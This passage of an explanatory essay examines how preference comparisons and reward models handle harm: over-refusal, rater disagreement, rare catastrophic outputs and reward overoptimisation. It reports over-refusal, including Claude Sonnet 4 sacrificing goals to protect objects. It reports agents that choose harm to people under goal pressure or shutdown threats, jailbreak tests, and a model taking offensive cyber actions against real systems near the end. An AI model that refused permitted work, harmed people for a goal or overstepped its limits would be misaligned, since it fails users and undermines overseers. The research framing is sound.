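Researchers on the team who knew the policies well then judged replies from three models without knowing which model had written them. They used 283 prompts that a model should answer and 70 that it should refuse:

| Training | Safe | Not over-refusing | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| Human safety data | 100.0% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
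| Rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

Rule-based rewards nearly eliminated the over-refusal that came with human safety data, but raw safety fell slightly, from 100% to 97.3%. The combined score is an F1 score, which is high only if both parts are high:

combined score = 2 × safe × not over-refusing / (safe + not over-refusing)

This treats a percentage point of safety as roughly equal to a percentage point of over-refusal. As a result, the model with no safety data scores higher than the one with human safety data. Someone who cares more about dangerous replies than unnecessary refusals could reasonably prefer the human-data model.

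The loss of safety looks larger on 790 unsafe prompts from real conversations with chatbots. OpenAI's own automatic measure classified 4.0% of replies from the model with rule-based rewards as unsafe, against 0.2% for the human-data model. That measure shares some statements with the training reward. Meta's Llama Guard 2 does not, and it also flagged more replies from the model with rule-based rewards, 4.8% against 1.2%. Mu and colleagues did not report how severe the unsafe replies were, so the extra ones could be mild insults or instructions for serious harm.

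Rules may not inherently cause over-refusal. In tests on smaller models, large, hand-set weights gave about the same safety as human data with much less over-refusal. Adding rule-based rewards to a reward model already trained on human safety data cut over-refusal by about 16 percentage points. Smaller graders produced models that were about as safe but refused more harmless requests.

On the smaller models, 0% of hard refusals were in the ideal style after training with helpfulness data alone, compared with 77% with rule-based rewards and 94% with human safety data. Human annotators could therefore teach a style very well once they had precise instructions and the gap in their data had been closed. Soft refusals were poor at first but improved when the researchers included more prompts about self-harm in training.

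The rules also reproduce their writers' faults. OpenAI's ideal hard refusal is the curt reply that Zheng and colleagues' participants liked least, and a reply would be marked down for offering an alternative. OpenAI's later safe-completion training does reward useful alternatives. For self-harm, the rules discourage listing any resources, to avoid giving a useless US hotline number to people in other countries, so an American in distress might not get the number either. But a developer can see these choices in the policy and change them, which is much harder when they are implicit in thousands of comparisons.

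Graders still help to counter over-refusal. For harmless prompts, *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) averages an ordinary reward model's score with GPT-5 mini's judgment of whether the reply is a refusal. The study also grades replies on a five-point scale, from a direct answer (1) to a reply that scolds the user or refuses even safe related requests (5). OpenAI's ideal hard refusal of 2024 would get a 3, and a refusal that offers a useful, safe alternative would get a 2.

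## What happens when harm depends on who asks and who judges?

The same reply can help one person and endanger another. A US hotline number is useless to someone who lives elsewhere, and the dose at which a common painkiller becomes toxic is routine information for a nurse but dangerous for a person in crisis. Suppose someone asks a chatbot for that dose without saying why. Reply A states the figure. Reply B leaves it out, asks whether the person is all right and says where to find help. If 60% of judges prefer A and 40% prefer B, the split could have at least three causes:

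| Cause | Why 40% chose B | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Circumstances | They pictured a person in crisis, while the others pictured a nurse | Finding out who is asking |
| Standards | Everyone pictured the same anonymous user, but 40% think a chatbot should never give such figures | Deciding whose standard applies |
| Error | Everyone would choose A on reflection, but 40% misread a reply or clicked the wrong one | More judges, or more careful ones |

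A reward model receives only the prompt and the replies, so it learns the same score gap in each case, with A log(0.6 / 0.4), or about 0.41 points, above B. Even the 40% error rate is plausible, given how often Anthropic's researchers disagreed with the HH workers.

Reinforcement learning then turns this narrow majority into an almost uniform rule. If the starting model writes A and B equally often and β = 0.1, the ideal trained model is about 58 times as likely to write A as B, since e^(0.405 / 0.1) ≈ 58. It therefore states the figure 98% of the time, both to nurses and to people in crisis. If some prompts said "I'm a nurse on a surgical ward", the reward model could learn different scores for the two situations. But a person in crisis may not mention the crisis, or may claim to be a nurse.

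### A hundred judges for one conversation

To separate these causes, researchers need many judgments of the same reply and some information about the judges. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) provides both. Its conversations come from the same collection of about 8,000 that Google gathered for LaMDA, in which people tried to provoke a chatbot. In one part, 123 Americans of different ages, genders and ethnic groups each judged the chatbot's last reply in 350 conversations. They answered 16 questions about harmful content, bias, misinformation, politics and policy violations, and a single "yes" made the reply unsafe. After the researchers removed 19 careless raters, each conversation had 104 ratings, compared with three to five in most datasets. The other part has 990 conversations with 60 to 70 ratings each, from raters in India and the United States.

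Just over 60% of the ratings in the smaller part were "safe", 33% were "unsafe" and 6% were "unsure". Google's safety experts had also labelled these conversations, and the raters' majority vote differed from the experts' label in 34% of them. In 30% of conversations the experts chose "unsafe" and the majority chose "safe", while the reverse happened in only 4%. Replacing the experts with a majority vote would therefore have made the standard much more lenient.

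*Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from the dataset in which a user suggested looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully replied that it would be there when the user returned. Of the 104 raters, 61 called the reply unsafe, including 70% of the 23 Black raters but only 36% of the 25 White raters. At those rates, a majority of three randomly chosen Black raters would call it unsafe about 78% of the time, compared with about 30% for three White raters. The researchers picked this conversation to illustrate the problem, so most gaps are probably smaller. Across all 1,340 conversations, they found that raters' ethnicity, gender and age mattered in combination, and that Indigenous and South Asian raters responded especially strongly to more harmful conversations, though only ten raters were Indigenous.

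Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that they could not yet separate sincere disagreement from carelessness or a badly designed task. Oesterling, Ren and colleagues made some progress on this with the same 350 conversations (*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, 2026). They listed the concepts present in each conversation, such as "model: changing the subject", and fitted a short set of rules for each rater to predict when that rater would choose "unsafe". They then compared each rater's rules with rules fitted to the experts' labels.

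Some raters had misunderstood the task and marked a reply unsafe because the user was abusive, even though the chatbot had responded well. Others objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing, although the instructions did not clearly allow or forbid changing the subject. Ratings also differed between groups. When a user insisted that the Earth was flat and the chatbot kindly steered the conversation towards Mount Everest, millennials tended to call the reply unsafe, while older raters were more accepting. This is a single conversation, and the researchers warn against using group patterns to predict what any individual will think. They also note that unclear instructions and differing values are hard to separate, because clarifying an instruction often means choosing between values.

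A rater's background only weakly predicts their judgments of harm. For *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 Americans rated the harmfulness of the same 150 prompts from 0 to 100. Features of the prompts, such as a risk to children, explained about 27% of the variation in ratings. Demographic and psychological traits of the raters explained about 2%, or 7% when the researchers allowed for combinations of traits.

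A person's own earlier ratings were more useful. When GPT-4.1 had seen 100 of a person's ratings, its predictions of that person's ratings for new prompts were off by 19.6 points on average, compared with 25.4 points when it had seen everyone's average ratings instead. Some of this improvement may come from learning how a person uses the scale, since Raj found that some people spread their ratings over a wider range than others.

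AI judges add errors of their own. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) tried 12 versions of an AI judge's instructions. Depending on the version, the judge called between 13.3% and 37.5% of DeepSeek V3's replies harmful. Most of that range remained when the versions differed only in surface wording, which should not affect the verdicts.

### Why training behaves like a Borda count

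Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a judge's choice but is missing from the reward model's input, including all three causes in the painkiller example. They prove that when hidden context is present and judges compare every pair of replies equally often, Bradley–Terry training ranks the replies by their Borda count. In a Borda vote, a candidate earns points for every rival that a voter ranks below it. A reply's Borda count is the average share of judges who prefer it to each of the other replies.

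Suppose the developer adds reply C, a flat refusal. The 60% of judges who picture a nurse rank the replies A, B, C. The 40% who picture a person in crisis rank them B, C, A.

| Reply | Preferred to A | Preferred to B | Preferred to C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: states the figure | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B: checks on the person and offers help | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C: flat refusal | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

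B now gets the highest score, although 60% of judges still prefer A to B. The result changed only because the data now include a reply that everyone ranks below B, so the outcome depends partly on which replies the developer happens to generate.

Judges can also exploit the rule by misreporting their preferences. If the 60% falsely claim to prefer C, the flat refusal, over B, then B's average falls to 40% and C's rises to 50%, so A wins with 60%. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that this incentive to misreport is a well-known weakness of Borda counts.

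A Borda count also ignores how much each person gains or loses. The researchers imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students. Training on their choices teaches the chatbot to mention the grant less often, which slightly helps most users and badly hurts the few who need it. In the painkiller example, suppose that choosing A over B gives a nurse 1 point and takes 100 from a person in crisis. If 60% of users are nurses, A still wins the comparison, even though it is worse by an average of 39.4 points (0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 100 = −39.4).

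Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that when comparisons have hidden context, no method can always recover the order of these averages, no matter how many comparisons it uses. They do not conclude that averages are always better. Giving little weight to extreme preferences hurts the students who need the grant, but it also limits the influence of a small group with dangerous demands.

### Scores with a spread

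Their own method, distributional preference learning, gives each reply a range of possible scores instead of one. In the simpler of its two versions, the reward model learns an average and a spread for each reply:

P(A chosen over B) = Φ((average of A − average of B) / √(spread of A² + spread of B²))

Φ converts the result into a probability using a bell curve, as in Thurstone's 1927 model. A wide spread is a sign that something missing from the text affects how people judge the reply. The other version learns a probability for each of several evenly spaced scores.

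A developer can then choose cautiously between replies by comparing the cutoffs for the lowest 1% of each reply's scores. If A has an average of 1 and a spread of 3, its cutoff is 1 − 2.33 × 3, or about −6. If B has an average of 0.8 and a spread of 0.5, its cutoff is about −0.4. The cautious developer would choose B, even though A has the higher average.

The researchers tested both versions on the helpfulness and harmlessness halves of the HH dataset, separately and combined. In the simpler version, the visible text accounted for 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% for the two combined. The method therefore detected that the combined data mixed answers to two different questions, even though it had no data on which question each worker had answered.

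They also tested the reward models on jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. Each test pair had a safe reply and a harmful one:

| Reward model | Training data | Preferred the harmful reply | Picked the more helpful reply on ordinary requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
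| Average and spread | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Average and spread, cautious | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Several possible scores | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Several possible scores, cautious | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The cautious rule roughly halved the standard model's failures in the better version, but learning a range of scores did not help by itself. If a developer knows which question each worker answered, it is more direct to train separate reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness, as Meta did. Combining a range of scores with the cautious rule is more useful when nobody recorded the context, for example when workers interpret the same instructions differently.

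The experiment did not test whether the method can detect differences between kinds of raters. A wide spread could also come from careless choices, so it does not show which of the three causes produced it. The cautious rule would probably favour B in the painkiller example, so the nurse would not get the figure either.

### Changing the user but not the request

In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) measured how much a reply's safety depends on the user. They wrote 48 questions about health and personal finance, based on what people ask on Reddit, and collected answers from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Professionals in each field described imaginary clients with low, medium and high vulnerability. A highly vulnerable client might be in debt, isolated and chronically ill. OpenAI's o3 then rated each answer's safety from 1 to 7, once for a generic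 user and once for one of the imaginary clients.

The answers scored about 5, or "safe", for a generic user and 5 to 6 for clients with low vulnerability, but the same answers scored about 3, or "somewhat unsafe", for highly vulnerable clients. The pattern held for all three chatbots in both fields.

The researchers also added one, three or five facts about the user to each question. For highly vulnerable clients, the chatbots' new answers scored almost 4, still about a point below the rating for a generic user. The facts that professionals considered most relevant worked no better than the ones people said they would be most likely to share, and the two lists were very similar.

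Kempermann and colleagues did not check o3's ratings against those of human experts. o3 may have marked answers down just because the profile listed many problems, so the direction of the effect is more trustworthy than its size. Giving a chatbot personal details could also lead to unequal treatment, as when models trained on the HH dataset refused harmless questions about some ethnic groups more often.

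Sometimes the setting makes an ordinary question dangerous to answer. *OOD-MMSafe* (Wen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) pairs 455 innocent-sounding questions with images that make a straightforward answer risky. GPT-5.1 missed the hazard 34.5% of the time, but only 1.5% of the time when the questions were rewritten to state a malicious purpose. The researchers selected questions that leading models got wrong, so ordinary failure rates should be lower, but the gap between the two versions is still large.

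Wen and colleagues also trained smaller models on safety comparisons with direct preference optimization. This mainly improved LLaVA-1.5-7B's detection of bad intent. The share of hazards it missed fell by 38.9 percentage points when the user stated a malicious purpose, but by only 14.1 points when the danger was in the image.

Harm can also build up over a conversation. A user might ask when a neighbour leaves for work, then how to befriend a guard dog, then how a certain lock works. Each answer could be harmless alone, but together they help with a burglary. HH workers saw the conversation so far and could have noticed such a pattern, but they could only choose between two versions of the next reply. If both versions explain the lock equally well, the choice cannot record that the chatbot should have become wary two questions earlier.

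Ganguli and colleagues' ratings of whole attacks come closer to capturing this kind of harm, but they do not identify the turn at which a conversation became dangerous. The DICES conversations run to five turns, but raters judged only the last reply. Kempermann and colleagues tested single questions and left for future work both longer conversations and chatbots that remember earlier conversations. These studies therefore cannot show how often individually acceptable replies add up to a harmful conversation.

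### Making the policy part of the input

Telling judges which situation to assume can reduce hidden context. In *Pluralis v0.1* (2026), a benchmark of prompts with images, raters judge safety and severity within an assigned cultural context and rate cultural appropriateness separately. Developers can also give an AI judge a written policy for each country or product.

But an AI judge may not follow the safety policy it is given. In *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) gave 13 AI judges altered safety policies. One allowed any mention of self-harm and banned any mention of sexual content, while another banned even neutral information about sensitive subjects. On prompts in four languages, the judges changed about 5% of their verdicts when they should have changed more than 15%. Removing the policy made almost no difference to their accuracy. When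 the researchers kept the same definitions but called the categories "1" and "2" instead of "safe" and "unsafe", the judges adapted more than twice as well. The judges could apparently interpret the new policies but defaulted to the ideas of safety they had learned in training.

*Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment*, by researchers at Meta and Johns Hopkins University, presents a reward model trained to follow such changes. The model takes a written policy as input, along with the conversation and the reply. A hospital's policy could allow replies that state toxic doses, while a public helpline's could forbid them. Reply A would then score well under the hospital's policy and badly under the helpline's.

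Training combines two kinds of data. For the first, the researchers added rules to a policy or removed them, then labelled the same reply safe or unsafe under the new version. The second is the pairs of stricter and looser policies that taught the model about severity, so training still relies on comparisons, but of policies instead of replies. The researchers read 100 of these pairs and agreed with the intended order 85% of the time.

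They tested the model on policies that it had not seen in training, using F1 scores that combine catching violations with avoiding false alarms:

| Model | CoSApien | DynaBench |
|---|---|---|
| Configurable reward model | 94.6% | 75.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, its starting point | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 86.9% | 38.2% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 84.0% | 13.1% |

The model improved greatly over its starting point on CoSApien, which has only 200 prompts, but only slightly on DynaBench. Comparisons between policies do not explain the improvement by themselves, since a version trained with them but without the added and removed rules scored 81.5% on CoSApien, about the same as the starting model. Adapting to a new policy seems to depend more on absolute labels, although the researchers did not test a version with the added and removed rules but no comparisons.

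The model also partly applied standards from outside the policy it was given. With a full policy, it flagged about 84% of replies that broke a given rule. Deleting the rule lowered the rate only to about 72%, while replacing the rule with explicit permission lowered it to about 14%. If a hospital simply left a ban on dosage figures out of its policy, the model might therefore still penalise replies that gave them.

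Chatbots other than the Arab publisher's also became less safe when trained with the model. In all five test settings, reinforcement learning with the model led to safety scores 6 to 15 percentage points lower than with an ordinary Llama model as the safety judge. The researchers did not study whether a chatbot could learn to satisfy the wording of a policy while defeating its purpose. A policy also describes a product rather than the person using it, so someone in crisis who used the hospital's chatbot would still get the figure unless the policy covered that case.

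### Who writes the policy?

One objection to adjustable standards is that they let whoever deploys the chatbot decide what counts as harm. A company could write a policy that treats criticism of its products as harmful, or one that allows abuse of people who never use the chatbot and have no say in its rules.

Dahlgren Lindström, Methnani and colleagues (2025), in *Helpful, harmless, honest?*, make a related criticism of RLHF, though they don't discuss configurable reward models. They object that Anthropic left the meaning of "harmful" to crowdworkers, although Askell and colleagues had warned that those who deploy an AI must "take responsibility for the way that alignment is defined". They also argue that many harms arise from how people and institutions use a system, which judges cannot see in isolated examples. On this view, a written policy makes it clearer who is responsible, but does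 not ensure that the people it affects helped write it.

A fixed reward model still has the problem, because its standards come from the developer and its annotators. Alloula and colleagues' results suggest that those standards often prevail even when a customer has written a different policy. If the company publishes a written policy, outsiders can at least read and dispute it.

The best answer to the objection is probably to let customers adjust some rules but not others. But the configurable reward model lets them add, remove or rewrite any category. The drop from 84% to 14% when a policy explicitly allows something is useful to a hospital that needs dosage figures, but a customer could use the same kind of permission to switch off a rule against helping someone build a weapon.

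## What can comparisons say about rare, catastrophic outputs?

Comparisons can miss even a harm that everyone recognises if it is rare enough. Suppose a chatbot gives working instructions for a nerve agent in one reply per million. A service that writes a billion replies would give those instructions about 1,000 times. Yet the developer may never collect a pair that contains such a reply. If one does turn up, it counts as a single lost comparison, however many people the instructions could kill.

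### Too rare to see

The harmlessness half of the HH dataset has 44,000 comparisons, or 88,000 replies. If each reply independently has a one-in-a-million chance of being catastrophic, the chance that the dataset contains at least one is:

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^88,000 ≈ 8%

Seeing no catastrophic replies is therefore weak evidence of safety. If none appear in n independent replies, the usual 95% upper limit on their rate is about 3/n. For 88,000 replies, that limit is about 3.4 in 100,000, which would allow 34,000 catastrophes in a billion replies. Lowering it to one in a million would require three million replies without a catastrophe, or 1.5 million comparisons, slightly more than Meta collected for Llama 2.

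These calculations assume that the replies are independent, that they come from the model people will use, and that judges can recognise a catastrophic reply. None of these assumptions holds for the HH dataset. Both replies in a pair answer the same prompt, and each conversation builds on earlier replies, so the 88,000 replies contain less information than the same number of independent ones. Nearly all of them came from an early model, and workers without training in chemistry could have overlooked a working recipe.

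Red-teaming improves the odds of finding a failure. If the workers' attacks made a catastrophic reply 1,000 times as likely, the dataset should contain about 88 such replies, and the chance of it containing none would be practically zero. But a clean result would put an upper limit on the failure rate only for those workers' attacks. To work out the rate in ordinary use, the developer would need to know how much the attacks raised the risk. Future attackers may also find methods the workers never tried.

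### Winning 9,999 times out of 10,000

Suppose that the developer does see the failure. A new chatbot gives a slightly better reply than the old one to 9,999 prompts out of 10,000 and a disastrous reply to the last. It wins 99.99% of the comparisons, which under the Bradley–Terry model is a lead of log(9,999), or about 9.2 points. The lead is the same whether the one bad reply insults the user or helps someone start an epidemic.

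An average of rewards can take the size of the disaster into account. If each slight improvement is worth 1 point and the disaster costs L points, then:

average change = (9,999 × 1 − L) / 10,000

The new chatbot is worse on average whenever L is more than 9,999. If L is a million, the average change is −99 points.

RLHF maximises average reward, so a large enough penalty for the disaster could outweigh the improvements, but the reward model learns its scores from comparisons. If 60% of judges prefer each slightly better reply and 95% recognise the disaster, the gaps are about 0.4 and 2.9 points, so the average still rises by about 0.4. Cancelling out the improvements would take a gap of more than 4,000 points for the disaster, and no realistic number of judges could establish a gap that large from their level of agreement.

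Bai and colleagues suggested in a footnote that penalising bad behaviour more strongly might improve their models' worst outputs. A developer can do this by changing the scores before reinforcement learning, but has to decide how much to change them without guidance from the comparisons.

As with other differences in severity, how much harm a catastrophic reply would do matters less if training can correct it without making other replies worse. The win rate misleads most when a developer uses it to choose between two finished models, or when a change improves replies to common requests but creates a new risk on rare ones.

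### Estimating what nobody has sampled

Some researchers have tried to measure rare failures without waiting for them to happen. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) studied very small language models with one, two and four layers. They chose tokens that the models produced between once in 100,000 inputs and once in a billion. To find the true rates, they ran each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs, such as strings of Python code or English words. They then gave each estimation method only 65,536 runs, too few for most of these tokens to appear even once by chance.

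Their most accurate methods used importance sampling. This means searching for inputs that are likely to cause the rare output, then correcting for having looked in unusual places:

estimate = average of (hit × ordinary probability of the input / search probability of the input)

Suppose the search concentrates on inputs it draws 10,000 times as often as ordinary sampling would, and one in 100 of them causes the output. Each input that causes the output counts as 1/10,000 instead of 1, and the rest count as 0, so the estimated probability under ordinary sampling is 0.01 × 0.0001, or one in a million. A plain red-teaming dataset lacks this correction.

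Importance sampling works only if the search finds some failures. Wu and Hilton therefore tried methods that extrapolate from the model's internal activity on ordinary inputs. The better of these methods splits the activity just before the output into two uncorrelated parts and treats them as independent. Combining every first part with every second part turns 65,536 observations into about 4.3 billion artificial ones, some of which may produce the rare token. This method was less accurate than importance sampling but better than random sampling. Wu and Hilton still see promise in it because it could reveal a risk even when nobody can find an input that triggers the failure.

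A follow-up paper, *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026), broke a rare event into a chain of more common steps. For example, if one case in ten passes each of six successive steps, one in a million passes them all. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, this method beat Wu and Hilton's extrapolation on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with it on the two-layer one. When underestimates counted far more, the older method could do better because it tended to overestimate, which is often the safer mistake when the event is a catastrophe.

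Both studies estimated the probability of a single token on artificial inputs. A developer could block one dangerous token, as Wu and Hilton point out, while real disasters would involve long replies or a series of actions. They suggest defining the event by how another model rates the whole output, which would be an absolute judgment.

### Forecasting from a thousand queries

A method from researchers at Anthropic and two academic groups comes closer to real use. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, began from the fact that a query which gets a refusal today may get a harmful answer if someone repeats it often enough. They therefore estimated each query's probability of producing the harmful behaviour, even if it had never done so in testing. The queries with the highest probabilities carry most of the risk, and those probabilities tend to grow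 in a regular way as the number of queries increases:

−log(−log(highest probability among n queries)) ≈ a + b × log n

The researchers estimated a and b from the ten riskiest queries in a small test and extended the line. With invented numbers, a forecast might look like this:

| Number of queries | Chance that the riskiest query gets a harmful reply | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Test |
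| 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | Test |
| 10,000 | 1 in 15,000 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 in 3,000 | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 800 | Forecast |

Jones and colleagues checked their forecasts by generating 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances and testing them on Claude models. Most of the tests measured the probability of one specific harmful answer. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true figure 86% of the time. Across all the sample sizes they tried, this fell to 72%. Their forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that extrapolated from typical queries.

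A smaller test came closer to real misuse. The researchers sampled at least 100 replies per query from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked whether any contained a key piece of the instructions. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the riskiest query would succeed more than half the time.

Small risks also add up across queries. If 100,000 different queries each have a one-in-100,000 chance of getting a harmful reply, the chance of at least one harmful reply is about 63%, although no single query looks dangerous.

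These forecasts need far less data than waiting for a failure, but they assume that future queries will resemble the test queries. People trying to break a model will change their approach when an attempt fails. The researchers checked the forecasts only for deployments up to about 1,000 times as large as the test, while popular chatbots receive billions of queries. Unlike comparisons, the forecasts also require a developer to name the harmful behaviour in advance and recognise it in a single reply.

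### Training on the worst replies

Finding a rare failure does not remove it, and ordinary reinforcement learning has its own sampling problem. Training directly lowers the probability of a bad reply only when the model happens to write that reply. As the model improves, it writes fewer bad replies, and so receives fewer corrections for the ones it can still produce. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2025) sets out to solve this problem.

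Their remedy is to train a second model to write low-scoring replies that the chatbot could plausibly produce. The chatbot then learns to make those replies less likely, while ordinary training maintains its average reward. In a small demonstration, a model completed "This man is a" with at most two tokens, so the researchers could calculate the total probability of a swear word exactly. Standard training cut this probability quickly and then made little further progress. The new method reduced it much further, with almost no difference in average reward.

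The researchers also tested models with 135 million and one billion parameters on a mix of ordinary and adversarial prompts. For the same number of generated replies, their method gave a better balance between average performance and the share of very bad replies. When they reduced the penalty for drift, however, the models took longer to train and standard methods did better. Those methods updated the chatbot twice as many times for the same number of replies. The new method also requires a model that is good at writing harmful replies, which would be dangerous if stolen. Replies counted as "very bad" only if a reward model gave them a low score, so a disastrous reply that it scored too high would not count.

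Another approach changes what training tries to maximise. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a measure called conditional value at risk, which is the average reward of only the worst fraction of replies. Here is how it could change the choice between two chatbots, using invented rewards for 100 replies from each:

| Rewards | Average of all replies | Average of worst 5% |
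|---|---|---|
| Chatbot A: 99 replies score 1, and one scores −50 | 0.49 | −9.2 |
| Chatbot B: all 100 replies score 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.4 |

Ordinary RLHF would favour A, while training on the worst 5% would favour B. *Risk-Averse Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025) used this idea to make text more positive and less toxic, tasks in which bad outputs are much more common than one in a million.

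Chittepu and colleagues (2026) limit the whole distribution of harm scores by comparing replies by rank. They sort the scores of the trained model's replies and of the starting model's replies, then compare the lowest with the lowest, and so on up to the highest. Training must achieve a set total reduction across the ranks, and a developer can weight every rank equally or put all the weight on the most harmful replies. With equal weights, large improvements among mild replies could meet the target even if the worst replies got worse, because the total counts reductions but does not subtract increases. The researchers say that such increases usually shrink towards zero during training.

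They trained a three-billion-parameter model in several ways and compared the version whose training focused on the worst replies with Safe RLHF, which limits only the average cost. The cost model classed 97% of the new version's replies as safe, compared with 93% for Safe RLHF and 55% for the starting model. The new version had a higher average cost than Safe RLHF but a lower cost among its worst replies, which was the intended trade-off. It also scored lower on the reward model's measure of helpfulness.

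The evidence from outside the training data is weaker. In GPT-4o-mini's comparisons of replies to HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, the new version won 28.6% of the time and Safe RLHF won 24.9%, with the rest tied. That difference is smaller than the variation between training runs. A win rate is also a poor test of a method meant to prevent rare disasters, since one terrible reply among hundreds would barely change it.

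Training on the worst fraction of replies gives rare failures more weight, but it doesn't solve the sampling problem by itself. If one reply in a million is catastrophic, only one in 50,000 of the worst 5% is, and a typical batch of training replies will not contain one. The measure also depends on the scores of the worst replies, and Chittepu and colleagues' cost model learned its scores from comparisons alone.

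### Why a penalty for drift may not help

Developers also rely on the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model. If that model almost never writes a catastrophic reply, keeping close to it seems like a safeguard. But the penalty measures average drift, and a reply can become far more likely without changing the average much. If its probability rises from q to a larger but still small α, the added drift is approximately:

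α × log(α / q)

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that the result depends on how often the reward model makes very large errors. Errors are "heavy-tailed" if huge ones are rare but not extremely rare, as with losses from earthquakes. With light-tailed errors, such as those that follow a bell curve, the probability of an error falls much faster as its size grows.

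Suppose that the reward model scores a certain reply a million points too high, and that training raises the reply's frequency to once in 10,000. That adds 100 points to the average reward. The two examples below differ only in how rare the reply was to begin with:

| Type of error | Starting probability of the reply | Gain in average reward | Added drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy-tailed: errors ten times as large are 100 times as rare | 1 in a trillion | 100 | 0.002 |
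| Light-tailed: each extra point makes an error about 2.7 times as rare | e^(−1,000,000) | 100 | 100 |

Many developers adjust the penalty to keep total drift near a target. A target of 10 would rule out the light-tailed case but have almost no effect on the heavy-tailed one. Kwa and colleagues show that with heavy-tailed errors, average reward can grow without limit while drift shrinks towards zero and the replies are no better than the starting model's. Their proof is about training that fails to improve the replies, but the same arithmetic applies if the overrated reply is dangerous. A chatbot that wrote such a reply once in 10,000 times would write it 100,000 times in a billion replies.

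The tests were more reassuring than the theory. The researchers used two public reward models to score random text, and used the larger one to score replies from a Llama chatbot as well. The scores looked mostly light-tailed, although one set was ambiguous. The researchers also searched for text that the larger model would greatly overrate. Producing the best example they found 1% of the time would have added about 13 to the drift and less than 0.03 to the average reward. But light-tailed scores only suggest that the errors are light-tailed too, and future reward models may behave differently. The proof is also limited, since it shows that such an outcome is possible but doesn't show that training will find it.

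Capping the reward prevents the problem, and a developer can cap high scores while still penalizing catastrophes severely. *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests limiting how much more likely any single action can become. If no reply could become more than 100 times as likely, the probability of the one-in-a-trillion reply could rise to at most one in ten billion.

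### When the harm is an action

An AI agent, a model that uses tools to carry out tasks, can do harm without writing anything that looks harmful. It may take hundreds of steps before anyone checks the result. If each step independently has a one-in-10,000 chance of a serious mistake, a task of 1,000 steps has about a 10% chance of at least one. Judges could in principle compare two complete records of an agent's work, but they would have to follow every step and know what it changed in the outside world. Comparing only the next step would miss harm that builds up gradually, as comparing single replies would in a long conversation.

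An agent also has to act on what it has learned about harm. Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2025), in *MANAGERBENCH*, tested this with written scenarios in which a model plays a manager with a goal, such as raising crop yields. The model must choose between an option that achieves the goal but harms people, for example by causing minor injuries to farm workers, and a safe option that performs worse. It may also face pressure, such as a threat to shut it down if it misses its target. In a second set of scenarios, the harmful option damages only cheap, replaceable objects, and a sensible manager should accept the damage.

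The main test has 1,428 scenarios with harm to people and 1,012 with harm to objects. The overall score is high only if a model does well on both:

| Model, 2025 | Avoids harming people | Accepts damage to objects | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 32B | 20.5% | 97.4% | 33.9 |
| GPT-4o | 44.1% | 97.3% | 60.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56.0% | 84.6% | 67.4 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning effort | 87.5% | 44.1% | 58.6 |
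| Claude Sonnet 4 | 95.9% | 12.9% | 22.7 |

When Simhi and colleagues asked the models directly how harmful the options were, the models' answers agreed with people's judgments. So the models that chose harm had mostly recognised it but gave more weight to the goal. Stressing the goal's importance in the prompt lowered some models' safety scores by at least ten percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4 had the opposite problem, which resembles over-refusal in chatbots. It usually gave up its goal to protect furniture and similar objects.

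Comparisons teach a model which of two replies is more harmful, and most of these models could already make that kind of judgment. They lacked a sound way of weighing the harm against a goal. But the scenarios are artificial. A real agent could look for a third option or ask a person, and choosing an answer in a test is different from acting on it.

Evidence from a newer model suggests that the gap between judgment and action also occurs outside written scenarios. In 2026, Anthropic studied incidents in which its models took offensive actions against real systems during cybersecurity exercises. When researchers edited a transcript to make it clearer that the situation was not a simulation, Claude Mythos 5 still took offensive actions, though it acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells the model to carry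 out a cyberattack.

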